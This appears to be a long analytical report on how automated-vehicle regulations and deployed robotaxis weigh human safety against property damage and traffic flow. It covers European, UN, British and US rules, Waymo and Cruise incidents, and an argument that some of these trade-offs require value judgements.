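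Sharing the outages equally adds little lost energy because the two lines are close substitutes. If cutting the valley line lost 100 MWh a day, equalizing losses per home would mean cutting each line for five days and losing 600 MWh, three times the minimum. A fairness rule with a fixed λ would then lead to less sharing, whereas a strict equality rule would require equal losses however much energy was lost. It might even require switching off the valley on a calm day, when no line is dangerous, to even out the season's totals.

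Grid operators have one advantage over a car: they know which communities they have burdened and can make up for it next time. A car usually encounters a stranger only once and has no record of the risks it has imposed. The operator of a shuttle fleet is in between, since it could record how much risk its vehicles impose on each street over a year and slow them down where the total is high.

A fair comparison also has to count the protection each town gets from the outages, not just its hours without power. If a spark from the ridge line would burn the ridge town, the outages protect its own residents. If the wind would carry the fire down to the valley, the ridge town is losing power to protect other people's homes, and it has a much stronger case for taking turns or for compensation.

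## How do laws and official codes rank life, property and traffic flow?

Since 2017, governments have been writing priorities for automated vehicles into codes and laws, nearly all of which put human life first. A planner needs more detail, such as whether that priority covers everyday driving or only emergencies, and how small a risk must be before reaching the destination matters more.

### Germany's code and statute

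In June 2017, an ethics commission of the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. Under Rule 7, protecting human life has the highest priority once a dangerous situation has become unavoidable, and the software must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between possible victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

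Those last two provisions are hard to reconcile, because a planner that minimises expected injuries will sometimes endanger one person to spare five. A possible answer is that such programming lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who that one person will be. The commission acknowledged that it had not fully agreed on the question.

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account, with human life ranked highest. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

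The statute is less definite about injuries than the code. If a lorry must either break someone's wrist or wreck a $2 million scanner, Rule 7 protects the wrist. The statute gives life the highest priority but only requires the system to consider the importance of everything else. A German court would very probably put the wrist first too, but it would have to interpret the statute to do so.

Neither text deals well with probabilities, because both describe a choice between harms as if the outcome of each manoeuvre were certain. A planner usually has only estimated probabilities to compare.

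Section 1e also covers a common conflict between obeying the law and making progress, and it always requires the software to put the law first. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must stop safely and then propose manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow one.

### Life first in everyday driving

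*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its wording on personal characteristics is close to the German statute's, but it covers some conflicts that the statute leaves open.

| Conflict | German commission (2017) | German statute (2021) | European Commission (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury or expensive property | Accept the property damage | Consider the importance of each | No specific rule |
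| A younger person or an older one | No distinction by age | No weighting by personal traits | No weighting by personal traits |
| One person or five | No offsetting, but reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Passengers or people outside | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No specific rule | People outside must not rank below passengers |

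The EU rule on passengers constrains designers. Ethical Valence Theory, for example, would let a car give its own passengers some priority over pedestrians, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. However, the rule does not stop a designer from ranking pedestrians above passengers.

The EU regulation also gives human life the highest priority during ordinary driving, whereas the German texts do so when harm is unavoidable. The previous item on the same list requires the vehicle to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant that engineers must minimize expected injuries before considering anything else, because the shuttle behind the cyclist would then have to stop until the street was empty, and the requirement about traffic flow would almost never matter.

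The priority is better read together with the regulation's test for acceptable risk. Manufacturers must show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Below this threshold, a designer has room to consider delay. But the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the art.

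Only a few of these trade-offs come with figures. One regulation normally limits combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 metres per second squared in vehicles meant for standing or unrestrained passengers, so that people don't fall. At that rate, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop. At 8 metres per second squared, roughly the limit for good tyres on a dry road, it needs about 12. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, the shuttle can't stop in time without exceeding the regulation's limit, but braking that hard could make standing passengers fall. Under the regulation, exceeding the limit "might be appropriate" in an emergency, but there is no rule for deciding when.

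European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March, adding an annex of technical specifications for automated valet parking.

### Which groups may end up worse off?

Overall risk can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose robotaxis replace human drivers in a city, and serious injuries fall from 100 a year to 40 among vehicle occupants but rise from 20 to 22 among cyclists. The total drops from 120 to 62, so the robotaxis would easily pass a test based on the overall figure.

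They would fail the test that an expert group proposed to the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The group recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also wanted vehicles to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where necessary to give them the same protection as other road users. The regulation's version of this second recommendation is much weaker, because it says a vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions "should" take vulnerability into account, whereas most of the surrounding requirements use "shall".

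The group doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a vehicle does in an unavoidable crash. It proposed that the vehicle's behaviour could count as ethical if it resulted from continuous risk management aimed at improving safety and equality between categories of road users. The Munich planner follows this advice fairly closely, since it distributes small risks in every planning cycle, not only in dilemmas.

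The no-category-worse-off test protects cyclists without levelling down. If cyclists' injuries had fallen from 20 to 18, the robotaxis would pass, even though cyclists' share of all serious injuries would have risen from 17% to 31%. But the result depends on how the categories are drawn. A fall in injuries among cyclists as a whole could hide a rise among children on bicycles, and the smaller the category, the longer it takes to tell a real increase from chance.

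### A competent and careful driver

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members mostly approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US support them.

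Neither text is yet binding everywhere. Parties to the 1958 treaty have six months from a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under the 1998 treaty, each country follows its own national process and can decline to adopt a regulation by giving written reasons, according to the US road safety agency's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026).

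According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This could be much stricter than a comparison with human driving in general. If drivers on certain roads cause an average of ten serious injuries per 10 million miles, and the competent and careful ones cause six, a system that causes eight would be safer than average but wouldn't meet the UN standard.

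However, nobody has set a figure like six. According to a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulations rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after deployment, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a July proposal to treat the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, and no approach would count as better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different definitions of that driver.

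"Unreasonable risk" is no easier to define. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the engineering body SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem amounts to an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk in the conditions for which the system is designed. This definition is circular. It names the factors to analyze, but someone must still decide what frequency and severity make a risk unreasonable.

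The rules on collisions put more weight on causation. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global regulation by the law firm Sidley, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. Taken literally, the first requirement treats a scraped parked car and an injured cyclist alike, so it doesn't rank life above property. The second does so indirectly, because if a child runs out and the vehicle can't avoid hitting something, hitting a parked car is the less severe collision.

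SAE also proposed guidance for collisions during testing before approval. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if its system contributed, show how it had addressed the problem. It would not have to guarantee that an approved vehicle will never cause a crash.

### Unreasonable disruption of traffic

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation 185 deals with unreasonable disruption of traffic. Almost any manoeuvre makes somebody else slow down, so the rule's meaning depends heavily on how "unreasonable" is interpreted. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises clearer guidance that Britain proposed in April 2026. Under the proposal, a vehicle may join a road from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights, or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed.

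These examples establish that ordinary caution is acceptable. By analogy, the shuttle could wait thirty seconds behind a cyclist, but a ten-minute stop for no significant gain in safety would probably be unreasonable. The examples don't show how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies in the cases between. An engineer couldn't use them to decide, for instance, whether a vehicle should hold up twenty drivers for a minute to halve a one-in-a-million risk.

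The guidance is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. If adopted, the guidance would help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements, but it would not create new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Are animals road users?

In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals' interests, proposed including animals in the UN definition of "other road user". The other experts pointed out that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, since an annex described their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some worried about changing such an important definition and asked whether vehicles would have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the discussion until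 July, so the regulation went to a vote in June without the change.

A July proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would interpret the definition instead of amending it, so that "other road user" covers sentient beings who can't be expected to follow traffic rules, such as children and animals. A companion proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would add children and animals to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including when they are underneath the vehicle. The experts accepted many changes to the guidance at the July meeting, but the summaries of that meeting and of the next phase of work in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) mention no decision about animals.

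Recognizing animals as road users would matter most where they are now treated merely as obstacles. A manufacturer's safety case would have to cover the risk to a deer as well as the danger that hitting it poses to passengers. Recognition would not determine how hard a vehicle should brake for a dog when braking might injure someone inside. The German code answers that question by placing animals with property, below people. The July proposal groups animals with children only because both are unpredictable, so the grouping does not indicate how much harm to each should count.

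### Why Britain rejected a numerical target

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government published a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June for a consultation that closed on 9 September.

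Some people had suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government argued against this because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It added that collision rates differ between types of road, that local police records aren't always reliable, and that injury figures arrive too late to help officials decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

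The statistical objection is strong for deaths. If human drivers cause about one death per 200 million miles, which is roughly the British rate, a new fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death before its operator could be 95% confident that it was safer. Showing a difference in more frequent events takes far less driving. The consultation cites an insurance study in which Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Those figures come from one company on American roads, but they suggest that a target based on injury claims could become practical once British fleets grow.

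The objections are therefore stronger against setting a target at authorisation than against setting one later. The transport secretary must assess the fleet's performance every year, but the draft sets no numerical target for that assessment either. The government does have a numerical target for the whole road network, a 65% reduction in deaths and serious injuries by 2035.

### Higher safety or earlier deployment?

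The Act would also have allowed a standard higher than the careful and competent driver. Some respondents thought the lower standard unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk. A report by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The government replied that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard, and that the behaviour people associated with it was largely what they already expected of careful and competent drivers. It added that a higher standard would impose requirements beyond the international ones and delay deployment. The draft describes the choice as a balance between road safety and "not preventing the realisation of safety benefits".

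Whether a lower or a higher safety standard would prevent more injuries depends on how safe the vehicles meeting each standard are and how soon they would be ready. As a hypothetical example, suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries a year on certain routes. Vehicles that meet the lower standard would cause 60 and are ready now, while those that meet the higher standard would cause 40 but need two more years.

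| Years from now | Total injuries with the lower standard | Total injuries with the higher standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 200 |
| 4 | 240 | 280 |
| 6 | 360 | 360 |
| 8 | 480 | 440 |

The higher standard comes out ahead only after six years, and may never do so if the early vehicles improve in the meantime, as software often does. If the delay is only six months, the higher standard comes out ahead after eighteen months. The government does not estimate the delay or the difference in safety, so its conclusion is plausible but unproven.

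The draft also assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful and competent driver will be as safe as one. That inference is weaker for machines, because a driving examiner can reasonably assume that a person who brakes for one child will see the next, whereas a detector may miss children more often than adults. The government accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks, which is a good reason to check injuries as well as behaviour.

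### Principle 6 and disproportionate risk

The draft lists ten principles without ranking them, and none mentions property damage or delay. A vehicle that has to cross a solid line to avoid a hazard may face a conflict between the first principle, on traffic law, and the third, on responding to hazards. Officials must have "particular regard" to both. In rulebook terms, the two are incomparable unless traffic law itself contains an exception.

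Principle 6 calls for safer roads for everyone, which includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users and avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The consultation's explanation is stricter: overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The explanation rules out the robotaxis that injure 22 cyclists a year instead of 20, but the principle may allow them, because two more injuries among cyclists might be proportionate to sixty fewer among occupants. The draft doesn't specify what the increase should be proportionate to, and a cyclist could fairly question whether other people's gains should count at all.

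Under Principle 7, vehicles should be considerate around people who are more at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. This doesn't conflict with the German and EU bans on weighing personal characteristics, because those bans apply when a vehicle can't avoid endangering one person or another. A vehicle can slow down near a school without ranking a child's life above an adult's. Ordinary driving and unavoidable crashes are harder to separate if a planner uses the same continuous calculation for both, because any extra weight for children would carry over into the crash unless the designer removed it.

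### US federal policy

The United States has no federal rule on how an automated vehicle should rank life, property and traffic flow. Federal safety standards mainly cover a vehicle's equipment and how well it protects people in a crash, and the states make traffic law. Federal law defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, death and injury. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall when a defect creates such a risk, so American regulators tend to decide which risks are unreasonable case by case, after vehicles are on the road.

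Much of NHTSA's current work involves removing obstacles and collecting data. The agency has reviewed how 81 safety standards could apply to new vehicle designs, and it expects this research to inform its modernisation of the rules. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed to keep collecting crash reports for three more years under requirements it had streamlined to reduce the burden on companies. When the agency requested comments on the draft global regulation, it asked about technical merit, compatibility with US standards, the effect on innovation, and supporting data, but included no specific question about who should bear the risk.

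NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases, work zones and vehicle behaviour after a crash, among others, but none specifically on conflicts between objectives. A section of the agency's 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* noted that safety, mobility and legality can conflict, and asked manufacturers to resolve such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, passengers and other road users. The guidance that replaced the policy in 2017 dropped this section.

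## What has happened when these goals conflicted in deployed vehicles?

US regulators mostly deal with automated vehicles after something has gone wrong, so recall reports and crash investigations best show how deployed software handles conflicting goals. Several of them involve the same conflict, in which staying stopped protects the people next to the car but may block everyone else.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

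US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, and wait until the lights go off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. The car then passed the whole left side of the bus, including the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation.

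Waymo explained the cause of such incidents that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and move it forward to clear the road, passing the bus illegally.

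These features had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. A simplified model shows how that could happen. Suppose the planner's penalty is 6 for passing the bus too early and 10 for impeding it, and the planner estimates the probability that the waiting car is impeding the bus as p. Waiting has an expected penalty of 10p, so driving on has the lower expected penalty when p is above 0.6. If the old software estimated p at 0.3 and the new software estimates it at 0.8, the car now drives on, even though the penalties are the same. If the stop arm had strict priority, the car would wait at any value of p.

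Waymo hasn't published how its planner compares these goals. But the remedy it describes amounts to a new ranking, in which the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus. The cause was therefore a priority error, which a change in prediction exposed.

Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a bus in Austin that was picking up students, this time because a remote worker gave the car wrong information. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal safety board, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent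 in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board had considered how often people do this before it decided on the recall, and Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes the company as confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. That may well be true, but the company gave no rates to support it. The Austin school district wanted a stricter standard and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars could be relied on to obey the law. The district said that Waymo refused. Waymo's management made this trade-off between service and safety itself, since changing the planner's weights could not have decided whether to operate at those times.

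The violations continued for some time. By late January, Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more in Austin on 25 March. In November, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's response that it had received no citations since March. The review is meant to establish what caused the later incidents. If most of them resemble the one on 12 January, correcting the software's priorities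 was necessary but could not have prevented them.

### The Cruise crash

In a crash involving a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, a perception error led the car to move out of the road when it should have stayed still. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane next to the one a Cruise car was in. A human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until the software detected wheel slip caused by her body and stopped the car. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for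 up to 100 feet.

According to Cruise, the software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software had failed to detect where the woman was.

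These were perception errors, but the design made them much more dangerous. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and their slightly delayed video showed the woman landing on the hood. If the car had waited for them, they could have told it to stay still. Suppose one in 1,000 crashes that look like side impacts leaves someone under the car, and each check takes 30 seconds. A thousand checks would block a lane for a little over eight hours. If each check held up 20 drivers, saving one person from being dragged would take about 167 hours of drivers' time, worth $3,300 at $20 an hour. Almost any reasonable estimate of the cost of a serious injury would justify that delay.

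Koopman recommends such a wait. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because its robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. His inference is plausible, but the investigators didn't examine Cruise's safety engineering.

He also criticises the car's driving before the crash. While the pedestrian was crossing the car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back into the lane. California law requires drivers to slow down, or take other action as needed, to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Braking as soon as she re-entered the lane would have avoided contact, but the car didn't send a braking command until about half a second later.

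Cruise changed its software and recalled 950 vehicles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had met with officials the day after the crash and not told them about the dragging. Cruise's chief executive left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and some cars caused trouble by standing at intersections while they waited for replies.

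The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all 70 were working and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. At 130 requests a minute, few cars would wait long. At 160, the queue would grow by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request would wait more than four minutes. So if cars request help slightly more often, because they are more cautious or more traffic signals are dark, they can block many intersections at once while they wait.

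In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., almost an hour after the surge began, according to the filing, which is the better source on timing. The company put passengers' journeys ahead of clearing the streets. A representative later told city officials that it hadn't cancelled trips in progress at once because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations.

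The delays affected safety as well as traffic. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its route, and a fire crew that had to move a Waymo so that other units could reach the burning substation. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six the previous Saturday.

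When a single car waits a few seconds for confirmation, it does little harm and may prevent a crash. The trouble in these events came from hundreds of cars waiting at once, which the software in each car did not account for, so a perception error or a bad priority within one car doesn't explain them very well. According to a commentary by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may need to free particular cars first. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the driving, but deciding when a car should ask for help is also part of its design.

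Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations.

### How fast to pass a school

On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica and a Waymo car hit her. She had minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver, as simulated by its model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14 mph.

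That comparison starts with both drivers already travelling at 17 mph. NHTSA notes that the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigation is examining how the cars are meant to behave in such places, including their speed. The braking figures give a rough idea of how much the starting speed mattered. For constant braking,

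(starting speed)² − (impact speed)² = 2 × braking × distance

Here the left side is 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. With the same braking over the same distance, a car starting at 15.9 mph or less would therefore have stopped before reaching her. Driving 1.1 mph slower would have added about 1.8 seconds to a 200-metre stretch of road.

This calculation is easy after the crash, when the child's position is known. If another child ran out closer to the car, the same reasoning would lead to a speed of 12 mph, or 8, so the crash doesn't prove that 17 mph was too fast. But safety and performance do conflict here, and better detection would not remove the conflict, since Waymo says its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge.

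After the collision, the car stayed in its lane. NTSB investigators report that a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. Koopman had recommended this sequence after the Cruise crash, and it blocked the lane only briefly.

### Injuries and property damage across the fleet

Individual incidents can't show how often safety and other goals conflict. The British government's consultation, *Automated vehicles*, cites two studies of Waymo's whole fleet, one of insurance claims and one of crashes.

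| Measure | Miles driven | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injuries | 56.7 million | 85% fewer |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 56.7 million | 92% fewer |
| Crashes that injured cyclists | 56.7 million | 82% fewer |
| Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 56.7 million | 82% fewer |

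Waymo has since passed 200 million miles, so both studies cover only part of its record. In March 2026, the company told San Francisco officials that its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in the city. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* gives a newer company figure of 95% for the whole fleet, but doesn't include the mileage or method behind it.

The insurance study compares liability claims per mile. It found nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims against Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Those are reductions of 88% for property and 92% for injuries, but with so few claims, chance could explain the difference between them. If the human rates are exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 95% for property and from 72% to 99% for injuries. The difference is no evidence that Waymo's software puts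 people ahead of property. The results suggest that the two goals rarely conflict in practice, since a car that avoids collisions protects both.

Liability claims also omit most crashes for which someone else was responsible. If a robotaxi brakes needlessly and another driver runs into the back of it, the claim will usually be against the other driver. Crash counts do include these crashes, but comparing them with human crash rates requires data on human driving in similar locations, on similar roads and at similar times of day, and an estimate of how many minor human crashes go unreported. Waymo conducted the crash study and supplied the data for the insurance study. The consultation describes both as based on peer-reviewed work.

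Measuring how much safety Waymo gives up for performance would require comparing its cars with the same cars driving more slowly or stopping more often. Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not show this, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still pass schools slightly too fast. Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm described above, including the school-bus violations in the recall report, none of which led to a collision, and a patient's 40-minute wait for an ambulance.

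### Making the cars more decisive

The clearest documented case of an operator making its cars more assertive came after the blackout. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It said that cars with information about an outage would cross intersections with dark traffic signals "more decisively".

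This change is probably right if the checks rarely prevent a mistake. If they prevent one dangerous crossing per 100,000 dark signals, dropping them for all 7,000 crossings on the day of the blackout would have added 0.07 dangerous crossings on average, while freeing many blocked intersections. If they prevent one per 500, dropping them would have added 14. Waymo knows how often its remote agents answer "no" but hasn't published the figure, and it hasn't reported how its cars have behaved at dark signals since the change.

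The school-bus update instead made the cars more willing to wait. So Waymo has changed what the cars do in particular situations, usually after a public failure in one of them, rather than just making them more assertive overall.

Two sets of incidents from 2026 suggest that the cars sometimes kept going when they should have stopped. HeadTopics reports that a Waymo with no passengers drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in late April, although its software had detected that the water might be too deep. The car slowed down but didn't stop. If that account is accurate, this is a clearer priority error than any of the others, because the software had detected the danger. HeadTopics also reports at least 13 cases in five weeks of Waymos entering closed construction zones. These details need better confirmation, because HeadTopics is a news aggregator and misstates what the remote agent was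 asked in the January school-bus incident. There is no evidence that the changes after the blackout contributed to either problem.

### What outsiders can't work out

Operators don't publish their planners' weights or priorities, and sometimes they withhold basic facts about behaviour too. When regulators first asked about the blackout, Waymo treated the number of stopped cars as confidential, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later, but San Francisco still can't see where each car stopped or for how long. The city wants those details to plan for earthquakes and fires. Cruise published a redacted version of the engineering report on its crash.

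Even full records of the cars' movements would not be enough to work out their priorities, because the same movement can result from different estimates of risk. Suppose a planner on the Santa Monica street chooses 17 mph over 15.9 mph, saving 1.8 seconds. If it estimates that the higher speed adds a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a child, its choice implies that avoiding the injury is worth less than 500 hours of delay. If it estimates the added chance at one in 1,000, the same choice implies a value of less than half an hour. The first figure might only mean that the planner gives too little weight to injuries, while the second would be indefensible.

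## Why can some conflicts not be resolved without a value judgement?

If Waymo published its planner's risk estimates, outsiders could work out how many hours of delay it accepts to avoid an injury. They would still have to decide whether that was the right number, and no further data about the cars could tell them. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Dominance ranks only some pairs of options.
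2. Any rule that ranks the other pairs uses information that the outcomes don't contain.
3. That information is a claim about what matters more, which is a value judgement.

The shuttle behind the cyclist is an extreme case of the first step, because none of its five options dominates another.

The second step considers two designers who both value an hour of delay at $20 and count property damage at face value. One values a serious injury at $10,000 and the other at $1 million. The first designer's shuttle passes at speed (option A), and the second's waits behind the cyclist (option C). The designers agree about every number in the table, and neither would choose a dominated option. A complete description of the outcomes is therefore consistent with both designers' rankings.

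The designers differ only over how much an injury matters compared with time and money. A rule that uses only information with no moral content, for example by picking at random or taking whichever option the software finds first, still involves a value judgement. Programming a shuttle to choose between A and C at random means treating A's nine extra injuries per million encounters as no reason to prefer C.

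The two designers need not be equally right. Valuing a serious injury at $10,000 may well be a mistake, but better measurements wouldn't correct it because it would be a mistake about values.

### Conflicts that need no judgement

Many conflicts can be resolved without weighing injuries against time. The simplest are those in which one option dominates another, as turning, climbing or descending dominated last-minute speed changes for helicopters. Choosing the dominant option still assumes that fewer injuries are better, but hardly anyone disputes that.

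Other conflicts are disputes about facts. Suppose two engineers both value avoiding a serious injury at $1 million, but one thinks that passing at speed causes 10 serious injuries per million encounters and the other thinks it causes 1.1. The first will want the shuttle to wait and the second will want it to pass, but enough data would settle their disagreement. Sometimes nobody can collect enough data, as with the tiny difference in injuries between C and D (stop until the street is empty), and deciding how cautious to be in the meantime requires a value judgement.

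In a third group of conflicts, people with very different values would make the same choice. Waiting behind the cyclist, for example, is best for almost any plausible monetary value placed on avoiding a serious injury. Ruling out the implausible figures is, strictly speaking, a value judgement, but few people would contest it.

That agreement depends on the numbers. If the road were so long and narrow that waiting took 30 minutes instead of 30 seconds, and an hour was still worth $20, waiting would be better than passing slowly only if avoiding a serious injury was worth more than about $2 million. Reasonable people put that value both above and below $2 million, so they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to wait.

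### Arrow's theorem with objectives as voters

A theorem about elections, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, severely limits what a designer can do with rankings alone. A designer who doesn't want to choose exchange rates might try this approach, ranking trajectories from safest to least safe, from quickest to slowest, and so on, because rankings need no common unit.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to science, where researchers choose between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. He put the criteria in place of voters, since each one ranks the theories. Injuries, property damage and delay can take the place of voters in the same way, with trajectories as the candidates. Arrow's conditions then become:

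- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking however the objectives rank the trajectories.
- Weak Pareto: a trajectory that is better than another on every objective comes ahead of it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two trajectories depends only on how each objective orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no objective on which being better always puts a trajectory ahead overall.

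The overall ranking must also be complete and free of cycles. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule meets all these conditions.

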